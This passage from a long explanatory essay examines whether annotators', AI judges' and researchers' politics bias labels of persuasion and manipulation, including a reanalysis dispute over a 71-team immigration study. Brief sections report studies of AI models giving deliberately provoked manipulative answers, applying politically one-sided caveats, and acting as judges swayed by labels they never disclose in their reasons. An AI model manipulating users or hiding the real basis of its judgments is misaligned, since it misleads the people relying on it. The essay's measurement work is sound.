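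### When annotators know the party

Annotators can also judge a text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration from election manifestos. Some statements had a randomly assigned party name and others had none. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration when they thought it came from the Greens, but the names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The results suggest that coders relied on the party name mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

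Seeing the name of a populist radical-right party made coders less likely to call a statement anti-immigration. A simple stereotype of these parties would have made them more likely to. One explanation is that coders expected harsh language from these parties, so they applied the label only to statements that were harsher than usual. Someone annotating persuasion could similarly excuse an appeal to fear from a politician who often makes them.

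This experiment concerns the party's reputation rather than the coder's politics. A left-wing and a right-wing coder could both assume that the Greens favour immigration and misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so adding coders from the other side would not correct the error.

Annotators may also pass their reactions to politicians on to a model. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024), a Polish team tested its own model, which was trained on human ratings to score text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Given only the names of 24 politicians, the model scored them between 42 and 57. Politicians from the governing coalition scored lowest, by about 3 to 6 points after an adjustment for gender. When the team retrained the model without texts that mentioned these politicians, the differences shrank but did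 not vanish.

Plisiecki and colleagues blame the human ratings. That is plausible, but people tend to criticise whoever governs, so the training texts may already have been harsher about the coalition's politicians. The raters' own politics don't offer an obvious explanation. When the team asked them whether the government should reduce differences in income, five agreed, five disagreed and five took neither side. The scores measure how positive a text sounds, not whether it is manipulative.

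### How a majority vote can widen a gap

Researchers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students marked whether conversations contained manipulation, and the majority decided. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Accusations are common in political argument, so political messages may produce many close votes.

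A vote can cancel out random mistakes, but it can't cancel out a slant that most of the annotators share. An invented example shows what happens instead. Take the mirrored pair about Medicaid, with Danny's message on the right and Maria's on the left. Suppose that every annotator flags the other side's message as manipulative with probability 0.6 and their own side's with probability 0.3. The annotators come from a pool that is 70% left-wing and 30% right-wing. The chance that one randomly chosen annotator flags each message is then:

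Danny's message: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

Maria's message: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39

Now suppose that three annotators, chosen independently, vote on each message. If p is the chance that one of them flags it, all three do so with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance of a majority:

3p² − 2p³

| Pool of annotators | One annotator flags Danny's message | One annotator flags Maria's message | Majority flags Danny's message | Majority flags Maria's message |
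|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% left-wing | 51% | 39% | 51.5% | 33.8% |
| Half and half | 45% | 45% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 70% right-wing | 39% | 51% | 33.8% | 51.5% |

The two messages use the same techniques, but the left-leaning pool flags Danny's more often, and the right-leaning pool flags Maria's more often. Majority voting widens the gap. With a single annotator from the left-leaning pool, the messages' chances of being flagged differ by 12 percentage points. With three annotators, the difference is almost 18 points, and with five, almost 22. A team that hired more annotators from the same pool would therefore get more consistent labels but a larger political gap.

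The size of the gap depends on the invented probabilities. If annotators flagged the other side's message 50% of the time and their own side's 40% of the time, majority votes from the left-leaning pool would flag Danny's message in 45.5% of cases and Maria's in 39.6%, a gap of about 6 points. The small bias Reins and Wiegmann found suggests that a small gap may be realistic for some judgments. The nudge experiments suggest that the gap could be larger when annotators dislike the goal.

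Using equal numbers of annotators from each side removes the gap in the table only because both sides are equally biased. If left-wing annotators behaved as before but right-wing annotators flagged both messages 45% of the time, the majority in a balanced pool would flag Danny's message 53.7% of the time and Maria's 31.6%. If only the right-wing annotators were biased, these figures would be reversed. Balance also removes the gap only on average. In a half-and-half pool, a quarter of three-person panels would contain annotators from one side only, so the label on a given message would still depend on which annotators saw it.

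### Labels of AI manipulation

All of this evidence comes from judgments of nudges, lies, toxic posts and manifestos. There appears to be no published study that compares how left-wing and right-wing annotators label manipulation by AI, so any claim about whether their politics bias those labels is an inference.

The nearest case is *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), in which annotators read sets of AI-generated answers and picked the most and least manipulative. In 72% of ratings, they judged an answer that researchers had provoked the model into making manipulative to be worse than the model's ordinary answer. But annotators agreed with each other on individual answers only 59% of the time. Two annotators who each independently picked the provoked answer with probability 0.72, regardless of its content, would agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). The ratings therefore show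 that the provoked answers were more manipulative on the whole, but they don't reliably identify which particular answers were.

As in the Google DeepMind study, such low agreement isn't by itself evidence of political bias. But the instructions to look for the response that was "more biased, dishonest, and less objective" could lower agreement further on political topics. A conservative and a liberal could both follow them carefully and choose different answers about immigration, because they would probably see bias in different places.

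Annotators may also react to the politics they attribute to the model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT changed fewer of people's mistaken beliefs, and that people argued back more, after they read a short message suggesting that it favours the other party. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to stay truthful. People who distrust a model in this way might also be quicker to label its arguments manipulative, but the experiment didn't measure how they label arguments.

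Some of the newest work on political manipulation by AI uses models to assign the labels. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a model matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as requests to criticise Christianity and to criticise Islam. A model judge compares the two responses using a list of 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side, and scores the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias.

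This avoids asking whether any single response is manipulative, but it still relies on people's judgment. Someone had to decide that Ronald Reagan is the right counterpart to Barack Obama, and gun control to Second Amendment rights. A reader who thinks one of the two subjects deserves more criticism will see a difference between the responses as accurate rather than manipulative. GPT-5.5 assigned the scores, so they also can't show whether Democrats and Republicans would notice the same techniques. Phan and colleagues used a different model as the judge during training, since model judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias.

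## Do AI models used as judges carry a political lean into their labels?

Studies of AI persuasion increasingly use a model to label messages, as Google DeepMind's team did with its policy conversations. These judges come from model families that lean left on political tests, but that doesn't prove their labels are biased. Experiments that change only the name attached to a text have found political effects on models' labels, though a large audit found no link between models' economic test scores and their labelling errors.

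### Test scores and labelling errors

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political tests, ten times each, to 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. On the Political Compass Test, 25 of the 26 fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most extreme scores, at −6.5 on the economic scale and −7.8 on the social one. The exception, Cohere's Command R, scored as left-wing and slightly authoritarian.

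The other two tests, SapplyValues and 8 Values, are also online questionnaires. SapplyValues scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. On its authority scale, 21 of the 26 models fell on the authoritarian side, mostly by a small margin. Models' social scores on the compass had almost no correlation with these authority scores (0.05) but a much stronger one with cultural progressivism (−0.64, which is negative because low compass scores are libertarian). For these models, a "libertarian" compass score seems to reflect progressive views on culture more than opposition to state power.

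The tests agreed more on economics, with a correlation of 0.55 between the compass and SapplyValues, but Grok 4 was still slightly left of centre on the compass and slightly right of centre on the other two tests.

Sakhawat and colleagues then showed each model the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,060 news articles and asked it to rate their political bias from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). This produced about 27,000 ratings. The reference labels came from Ground News, a website that averages three monitoring organisations' ratings of news outlets, so every article from an outlet gets the same label.

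| Reference label | Articles (approximate) | Ratings that matched it | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 19.2% | 1.3 |
| Left | 55 | 42.4% | 1.0 |
| Lean left | 311 | 31.4% | 0.9 |
| Centre | 353 | 47.6% | 0.7 |
| Lean right | 175 | 19.9% | 1.1 |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% | 1.6 |
| Far right | 28 | 2.1% | 1.9 |

In the larger categories, which provide better evidence, the models made bigger errors on articles from right-leaning outlets. They also matched the far-left label nine times as often as the far-right one, but there were only about three far-left articles. On average, the models rated articles 0.26 points further left than the reference labels, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction.

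Some of this shift may not come from political bias in the judge. The reference labels average about +0.09, slightly right of centre, so a judge that answered "centre" every time would appear to shift articles left by 0.09 points, a third of the observed shift. Articles are also labelled by outlet, so a right-wing newspaper's plain report of a storm counts as right-wing, and a model that correctly calls it neutral is marked wrong.

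These models rated neutral articles as leaning left, and they rated articles from right-wing outlets as more moderate than their reference labels. A left-leaning judge who mistakes their own views for the centre should instead see neutral articles as leaning right.

A model's economic position on the tests did not predict its errors on economic news (correlation 0.065). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the furthest left on the compass, shifted articles left by 0.21 points on average, while Grok 4, the closest to the economic centre, shifted them left by 0.38. But Sakhawat and colleagues checked only the economic scale, and almost all their models lean the same way, so comparing the models with each other would not reveal any error that their shared lean caused.

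### Changing only the name

A more direct test changes only the supposed author of a text. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) repeated Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's experiment on party names with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models. Each model labelled the same 200 Austrian manifesto statements as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. It labelled every statement with no party named and under each of four party names.

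Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely. Naming the radical-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The effect remained when Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore party labels.

The original results, which Vallejo Vera and Driggers reproduce, show that human coders shifted in the same directions. The Greens' name made them more likely to label a statement positive, and, as a simple stereotype would predict, the Freedom Party's name made them more likely to label it negative.

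Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models are more sensitive to party names than people are. The results for the Social Democrats support this, since the party's name affected the models but not the people. For the Greens, the comparison depends on the statistical method. Their name raised people's use of "positive" by 22 points. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that it raised the models' use by 13.9 points in one analysis and by 45.6 in another that accounts for differences between statements.

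These results show that models use party names when labelling statements, but not that they favour the left. Calling a statement pro-immigration isn't praise, and a party's name is evidence of what a vague statement means. One statement promised only "a modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. Relying on party names would be a fault in a judge of persuasion, though, because whether a message maligns a group should depend on the message's content.

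Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that models judged right-wing politicians less favourably and left-wing politicians more favourably in otherwise identical sentences. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, from far left to far right, into sentences that leave little room for interpretation, and had 16 models label the sentences for sentiment, leadership, policy intent and misconduct. One sentence, for example, reports that financial disclosures revealed someone's undisclosed business ties, which indicates a conflict of interest whoever that person is.

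This is the most direct evidence that a political lean can enter models' labels, but it doesn't show how many labels would change. The bias score for a name in a given sentence is

bias = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the model's score for the sentence with that name, based on the probability it gives each label, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation across all the names. If a model puts the probability of misconduct at 98% for the average politician, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a politician at 99% is two standard deviations worse than average but gets the same label as almost everyone else. A bias like this would mainly change the labels of borderline cases.

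Elbouanani and colleagues found that, across politicians, companies and countries, tuning reduced bias and larger models were more biased. On political tests, however, tuning usually moves models further left. This is another reason not to infer a model's labelling bias from its test score.

Some of the penalty for right-wing names may reflect public opinion about particular politicians. Before Spain's November 2026 election, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-20b to play 791 invented people reacting to 1,075 posts by three party leaders. The study showed each post without an author and under each leader's name, and scored reactions from −1 (reject) to +1 (support). Naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo as the author lowered support by 0.10, while naming Santiago Abascal, of the radical-right party Vox, lowered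 it by 0.19.

But the invented people on the right penalised Sánchez most, and each group ranked the leaders in the same order as the matching group in Spanish surveys. Although this experiment measured support rather than harm, it suggests that when researchers tell a model to judge messages as an ordinary voter would, the model may also adopt that voter's party loyalties.

Removing names from a text may not be enough. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) asked a model to explain its labels of articles' political lean and found that it associated some topics with a party regardless of what the article argued. For example, it linked climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans.

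Models don't always respond to information about the source. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans and three models rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained fallacies. People rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when told that a human had written them, compared with 2.40 when told nothing about the author. The models' ratings barely changed. This is encouraging because spotting a fallacy is similar to spotting a manipulative cue, but the comments covered politically neutral topics and the labels named no party. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, hiding the countries' names from the model judge also made little difference to its scores.

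A judge's explanations don't reliably reveal such effects. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), two model judges tended to favour answers labelled as recent or as written by a human, but never mentioned those labels in their reasons. No model in these experiments had to judge whether a persuasive message was manipulative, so the experiments don't show how much a party's name would affect that judgment.

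### Scoring the accuracy of AI advocates

The closest evidence about persuasion concerns accuracy ratings. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. A Perplexity model that could search the web then scored the accuracy of each chatbot message from 0 to 100.

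The pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower on average. Lin and colleagues' regression implies that the gap narrowed from about 35 points in the chatbot's first message to 9 in its fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate. In similar experiments, messages for the candidate further to the right also scored lower, but only by about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada under the standard instructions. Scores for arguments for and against legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts did not differ significantly.

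A study that counted inaccurate persuasion as harmful would therefore find more harm in the pro-Trump conversations. That result would be fair if the scores were accurate, but not if the scorer judged Trump's side more harshly. Lin and colleagues ran several checks for this bias.

A related Perplexity model rated 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had also rated. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, higher than the 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. This is good evidence that the model can tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones, but correlation is a poor test for political slant.

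Suppose that half the articles favour each side, that both halves are equally accurate, and that the fact-checkers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Now suppose that a scorer copies those ratings exactly, except that it adds 11.25 points to one side's articles and subtracts 11.25 from the other's. Its slant would create a 22.5-point gap from nothing, yet its correlation with the fact-checkers would still be

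25 / √(25² + 11.25²) = 0.91

To detect such a slant, the researchers would have to compare the model's errors on each side's articles separately.

Lin and colleagues also showed 80 of the chatbot's statements and the scorer's verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, participants agreed with every verdict, and the mean rating was 4.37 on a six-point scale. This check is more relevant because it used the actual messages and a politically balanced group, and it makes it less likely that the gap is entirely an artifact of the scoring. But participants saw the verdicts before giving their opinions, which may have influenced them. An overall average can also hide disagreement between the parties.

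Twelve other models, including one version of Grok, then wrote opening messages for 400 of the original conversations. The pro-Trump messages again scored lower, by about 49 points on average. The problem therefore extends beyond the chatbot in the main experiment. But the same Perplexity model scored these messages, so this check can't rule out a slant in the scorer.

Another difficulty is that some messages contained more opinion than fact. In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee asked whether anyone can fact-check the claim that Trump managed the Covid pandemic effectively. The scorer did grade opinions. It gave 80 to a passage praising Trump's courage when he was attacked, with a note that people disagreed about his moral courage, and 100 to a passage that called Harris a compelling choice for honest leadership.

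If such judgments explained most of the gap, it should have been much smaller in conversations about policy, but the regression implies a first-message gap of about 31 points on policy, compared with 38 on the candidates' personal qualities. Policy arguments contain opinions too, but a policy gap this large makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to praise and criticism of character. The small gap in Canada is also evidence against the scorer marking down every right-wing candidate, though not against it being harsher on Trump in particular.

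The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), suggest instead that models have uneven knowledge of the two sides. In that case, the scorer could be right that the chatbots' persuasion is less accurate for one side.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Comparing a model judge's labels with people's can reveal careless or random errors, but not a bias that the people share. For example, if 100 mirrored pairs of messages include exactly 50 manipulative messages on each side, a fair judge flags those 50 on each side, while a judge biased against the right might flag 60 right-wing messages, ten of them wrongly, and only 40 left-wing ones, missing ten.

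| Human labels | Judge's labels | Agreement | Right-wing and left-wing messages the judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | Slanted in the same way | 100% | 60 and 40 |
| Slanted | Fair | 90% | 50 and 50 |
| Fair | Slanted | 90% | 60 and 40 |

A team with slanted human labels would choose the slanted judge, because it agrees with those labels perfectly, while the fair judge would seem to make 20 mistakes in 200 messages. A score of 90% doesn't show whether the judge or the human labels are slanted, since a fair judge with slanted labels and a slanted judge with fair labels both produce it. Reversing left and right in the example would give the same agreement figures.

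In the Austrian experiment, for example, the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party shifted people's labels and models' labels in the same directions. A team that validated a model against people's labels for statements with those names attached would count some shared errors as correct answers.

It therefore matters who checks the judge, since labels can vary with annotators' politics, as *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found for American images and Dutch texts. Fu and colleagues validated their model judges' ratings of political lean against ratings from three unpaid volunteers in their own lab. Three colleagues may well have similar politics, and averaging their ratings would preserve any slant they shared. The correlation that Fu and colleagues reported would also have been the same if the model judges had rated every response one point further left.

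## Do researchers' politics change what they find?

Researchers choose a study's topics, write its definitions and decide which judge to trust. Their politics could therefore affect a study of persuasion even if every annotator and model judge were fair. The evidence comes from social science rather than AI research. In the most direct test, 71 teams analysed the same data on immigration, and researchers disagree about whether the teams' politics influenced their results.

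### How lopsided are the fields?

In *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) surveyed about 800 psychologists, and only 6% called themselves conservative overall. Respondents' views on economics and foreign policy were more varied. Most people invited did not reply, so the share of conservatives in the whole field could be higher if they were less willing to answer.

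Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) studied a narrower question in their immigration experiment, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They recruited teams through an open call on academic networks, professional associations and social media, so there is no response rate, but 73 of the 88 teams that filled in the first questionnaire finished the study. Most of the researchers were sociologists or political scientists.

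*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed the views of 158 researchers in 71 teams on immigration. Before they analysed any data, the researchers rated whether their country should make its immigration laws tougher (0) or relax them (6). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Some may have hidden restrictive views because the organisers could see their answers. The question also measures only one part of a person's politics, since a free-market economist might want relaxed immigration laws too.

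No one appears to have surveyed the politics of the people who evaluate AI persuasion. Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly been about when they expect particular advances and how much they worry about risks. Psychologists' politics are a poor guide to the politics of people who evaluate AI models, because many of those people trained in computer science and work for companies.

If 90% of the researchers in a field vote for the left, that is not evidence that their results are biased, because a conservative might reach the same findings with the same data. To show bias, a study has to find that results or judgments change with researchers' politics when the evidence stays the same.

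### Judging a study by its conclusion

Some experiments have done this with peer review, in which researchers assess each other's work. Borjas and Breznau describe one from 1975 by Abramowitz and colleagues, who gave psychologists a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscript had two versions, identical except that these activists had higher well-being than other students in one and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists had higher well-being.

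In Norway in 2022, Finseraas and colleagues asked researchers to rate an invented study of relations between the majority population and minorities. The researchers rated the same research design as better when the study's conclusion had left-liberal implications.

Because the conclusions were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference in ratings. The difference can be reasonable, since a surprising result is some reason to suspect a flaw in the method, and left-wing and right-wing reviewers find different results surprising. But a reviewer who applies stricter standards only to unwelcome conclusions will accept weak studies when they like the results.

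Economists also judge a statement partly by who they think said it. For *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) ran a randomised experiment in which they showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by prominent economists and varied the name attached. Participants agreed less when the name belonged to someone further from the mainstream of the profession. Party names have a similar effect on people who label manifestos, although being outside the economic mainstream is not the same as being on the left or the right.

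All three experiments concern opinions of finished work. The immigration experiment is different because the researchers produced the results themselves.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They used data from an international survey on whether government should be responsible for things such as jobs, health care and housing. Each team first reproduced a published study of 17 countries, which had found no effect, and then extended the analysis as it thought best.

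The organisers expressed every result as the change in the probability that someone supports government provision when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of −0.05 means that this probability falls by five percentage points. The middle 80% of the teams' 1,253 estimates ran from −0.071 to +0.052. Breznau and Borjas report in City Journal that more than half of the models showed no clear effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduces support, and 17% showed that it increases support.

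In the original analysis, which compared teams after adjusting for their methods, researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau argue that this adjustment removes the effect the analysis should detect. If a team that favours immigration picks a method because it gives a welcome answer, comparing that team only with others that used the same method will make its politics look irrelevant.

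They therefore compared the teams without adjusting for method. They counted 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half of each team's members had chosen 5 or 6. Of the other 40, they counted nine as anti-immigration because at least one member of each had chosen 1 or 2, and the remaining 31 as moderate.

The pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher on average than the anti-immigration teams', after adjustment for team size and the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. This means that if immigrants' share rose from 10% to 11%, the two groups' estimates of the change in support would differ by 8.5 percentage points. That difference is about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.15 (standard error 0.031), so the true difference could be small or very large.

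Borjas and Breznau trace much of the difference to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the answers about jobs, health and other programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
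- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and compared the combinations that each kind of team picked. The teams' different choices accounted for 0.058 of the 0.085 difference, or 68%. With another measure of the teams' views, the share was 54%. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

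That last pattern is less striking than it sounds because, with 71 teams and 58 combinations, some combinations may have been used by only one team. Such a combination was necessarily used by only one kind of team, and its average is just that team's result. The 68% could be too high for the same reason.

Borjas and Breznau also examined the scores other participants gave each team's methods. These reviewers did not know which team had used the methods or what results the methods had produced. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above the average, followed by anti-immigration teams at 0.03 and pro-immigration teams at −0.33. Teams with strong views may have scored lower because they did worse work, or because reviewers preferred conventional methods, which Borjas and Breznau point out are not necessarily the most accurate.

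Researchers' expectations had much less to do with the results. Before the analysis, 55% expected immigration to reduce support somewhat. These expectations were almost unrelated to their views on immigration law (a correlation of −0.08) and did not significantly predict their estimates. If politics did influence the results, it apparently did so through what researchers wanted to find rather than what they expected.

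### Four missing teams

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026) and reached the opposite conclusion. They reproduced the published numbers, but they argue that the link depends on a coding error and two other questionable decisions.

The dispute begins with the adjustment for academic discipline. In the supplement to their paper, Borjas and Breznau show how the difference between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams changes as they add adjustments.

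| Adjustments | Difference between the teams' estimates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Discipline | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Discipline, skills and experience | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Discipline, skills, experience and team size | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The unadjusted difference isn't statistically significant, but adjusting for discipline doubles it. Statisticians call this suppression, and it can happen for legitimate reasons, as an invented example with eight teams shows.

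| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 3 teams, average 0.00 | 1 team, estimate −0.08 |
| Political science | 1 team, estimate +0.16 | 3 teams, average +0.08 |
| All teams | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Here, pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.08 higher within each discipline. The overall averages are identical because most pro-immigration teams are sociologists, who report lower estimates, so the difference appears only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau defend their adjustment on these grounds, since disciplines teach different methods and may also attract people with different politics or shape their members' politics.

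In a comment quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl reply that suppression is rare and often indicates a badly specified model. They say that anyone relying on suppression needs to give a theoretical justification for it, and that Borjas and Breznau did not explain why discipline should have this effect.

Auspurg and Brüderl's more serious objection is to how Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into disciplines. The adjustment for discipline compares each team only with others in the same category, so a team alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated link between ideology and findings. This excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the claim about ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include those teams, the link was no longer statistically significant.

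They also found no link when they calculated and weighted the estimates as the original 2022 paper had done. Across all 84 models they ran, the link was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and in two close variants that the pair had presented as checks. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.10.

These counts can't settle the matter, because each side chose which models to include. If hundreds of models share a disputed choice, they add little evidence beyond a single model that makes it. There is also no neutral list of acceptable models. *Reply to Auspurg* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025), part of a separate exchange about robustness checks, argues that researchers often disagree about which models are justified.

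### Where the dispute stands

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to correct their conclusions. They point out that their original paper acknowledged its small sample. *Science Advances*, which published the original paper, does not appear to have issued a correction.

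Whether the categories were an error matters more for the researchers' reputations than for the result. Even if the categories were defensible, the finding is fragile, because it disappears when four of the 71 teams re-enter the comparison. The supplement does report similar differences with two other ways of coding disciplines, 0.068 using only the lead researcher's field and 0.080 using every combination of fields. The second is weak support, because finer categories tend to leave more teams alone in their category.

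In a preprint of the response, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl's checks may themselves be biased, because the two have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. But Auspurg and Brüderl may have chosen studies that already looked doubtful, and even if they are biased, they could still be right about the four missing teams.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks the underlying problem is noisy data. In *The new rule in economics* (2026), he mocks a table in the response that gives a star, the usual mark of statistical significance, to results with p < 0.20. If researchers' politics had no effect, about one comparison in five would still get a star by chance. But Gelman also rejects treating an effect as zero because it misses a threshold. An estimate one standard error from zero is still some evidence about the direction of an effect,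 provided nobody has selected it from many others.

This also counts against the blog post's suggestion that the study inadvertently showed no detectable bias. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the supplement, even with no adjustments, pro-immigration teams were 12 percentage points less likely than all other teams to report a large and statistically significant negative effect. They were no more likely to report a large positive one. This pattern doesn't depend on the disputed categories, but it rests on few large negative results. These made up about 16 of the anti-immigration teams' 134 estimates, 47 of the moderate teams' 544 and 16 of the pro-immigration teams' 575. The median team submitted 12 estimates, so one or two teams could have produced all 16 of the anti-immigration group's large negative results. Borjas and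 Breznau also describe their analysis as exploratory, because the organisers did not design the experiment to test for ideological bias.

Teams' results could also differ for reasons other than bias. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the experiment tested several hypotheses rather than one, because teams could choose among six measures of support, from pensions to housing, and several measures of immigration. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for health care, so two teams could report different results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate ordinary research, in which people start with a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

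It isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would prefer. A reader commenting on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state. Borjas and Breznau treat a rise in support as the result pro-immigration researchers would welcome, since social scientists often take support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion. If some of these researchers hoped for a fall in support instead, a real bias would be harder to see in the averages.

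Overall, the evidence that researchers' views shifted their average results is weak. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, and nobody in the dispute contests this.

### When everyone shares an assumption

The experiment compared teams with one another, so it could not have detected a bias that all of them shared. In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) are mainly concerned with shared assumptions, which the colleagues who hold them are unlikely to notice. They argue that a politically uniform field can build its values into its questions and methods, avoid topics with unwelcome answers, and misdescribe both liberals and conservatives.

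One of their examples is a study of people who deny "environmental realities". The researchers classed people as deniers partly for disagreeing that the world was heading for an ecological catastrophe. That is a prediction, and someone could doubt it while accepting the evidence on pollution and warming. Reanalysing the answers would not fix the problem, because the assumption is part of how the study defined denial. A conservative colleague might have objected to that definition before the study began.

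Duarte and colleagues conclude that psychology needs more researchers who aren't liberals. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with more than 30 commentaries, several of which agreed there was a problem but doubted this solution. Ditto and colleagues argued that political bias is persistent on both sides and often gets worse as people become more sophisticated. They expected more non-liberals to broaden the questions psychologists ask, but not to help the field reach the truth any faster. Gelman and the sociologist Neil Gross wrote that they had seen no evidence that politically diverse fields produce better research.

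Kessler and colleagues proposed that psychologists test their theories on a wide and systematic range of cases, rather than change who does the research. A conclusion that depended on a politically convenient selection of cases would then be more likely to fail. Duarte and colleagues conceded in the title of their response that increasing political diversity "may be harder than we thought", but maintained that it would help.

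Heterodox Academy, an organisation that campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, cited Borjas and Breznau's study in February 2026 as substantial evidence for mixed research teams. The reanalysis weakens that support. The study also did not test whether mixed teams are more accurate, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration that the teams were trying to estimate. The argument about shared assumptions doesn't depend on the study, but it has less direct evidence and relies mostly on examples. Critics can find examples of bad definitions in politically mixed fields too.

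### More room for judgment in persuasion research

No experiment has compared how left-wing and right-wing teams design studies of AI persuasion, so what follows is an inference from the immigration experiment. Its organisers fixed the hypothesis, the data and the published study that everyone started from, yet the results still ranged from large negative to large positive effects. A team studying harmful persuasion makes many more decisions for itself. It picks the policies to argue about, as Google DeepMind's researchers did, and then defines harm, lists the cues that count as manipulation and chooses who applies the labels.

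Researchers' politics therefore have more ways to affect a study of persuasion than they had in the immigration experiment. Senior officials rated a policy technique as more acceptable when it served a cause they liked, which suggests that expertise offers little protection against bias. However, this doesn't show that any particular team was biased, and the disputed immigration result gives no reliable estimate of how large such a bias would be.

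Engzell's point applies here too. If one team counts cherry-picked evidence as manipulation and another doesn't, they are measuring different things. The first may find more manipulation in right-wing messages while the second doesn't, and both results could be unbiased. But a headline that reported either result as the amount of "manipulation" would leave out how the team defined the word.

Some of these choices are easier to check than the ones in the immigration experiment. Anyone can read a list of eight cues and object that it leaves out cherry-picking, but finding that four teams had dropped out of a statistical adjustment took a reanalysis of the data. Readers can't see other choices at all, because a team can try several model judges, or several wordings of the instructions, and publish only the version whose labels look right to it.

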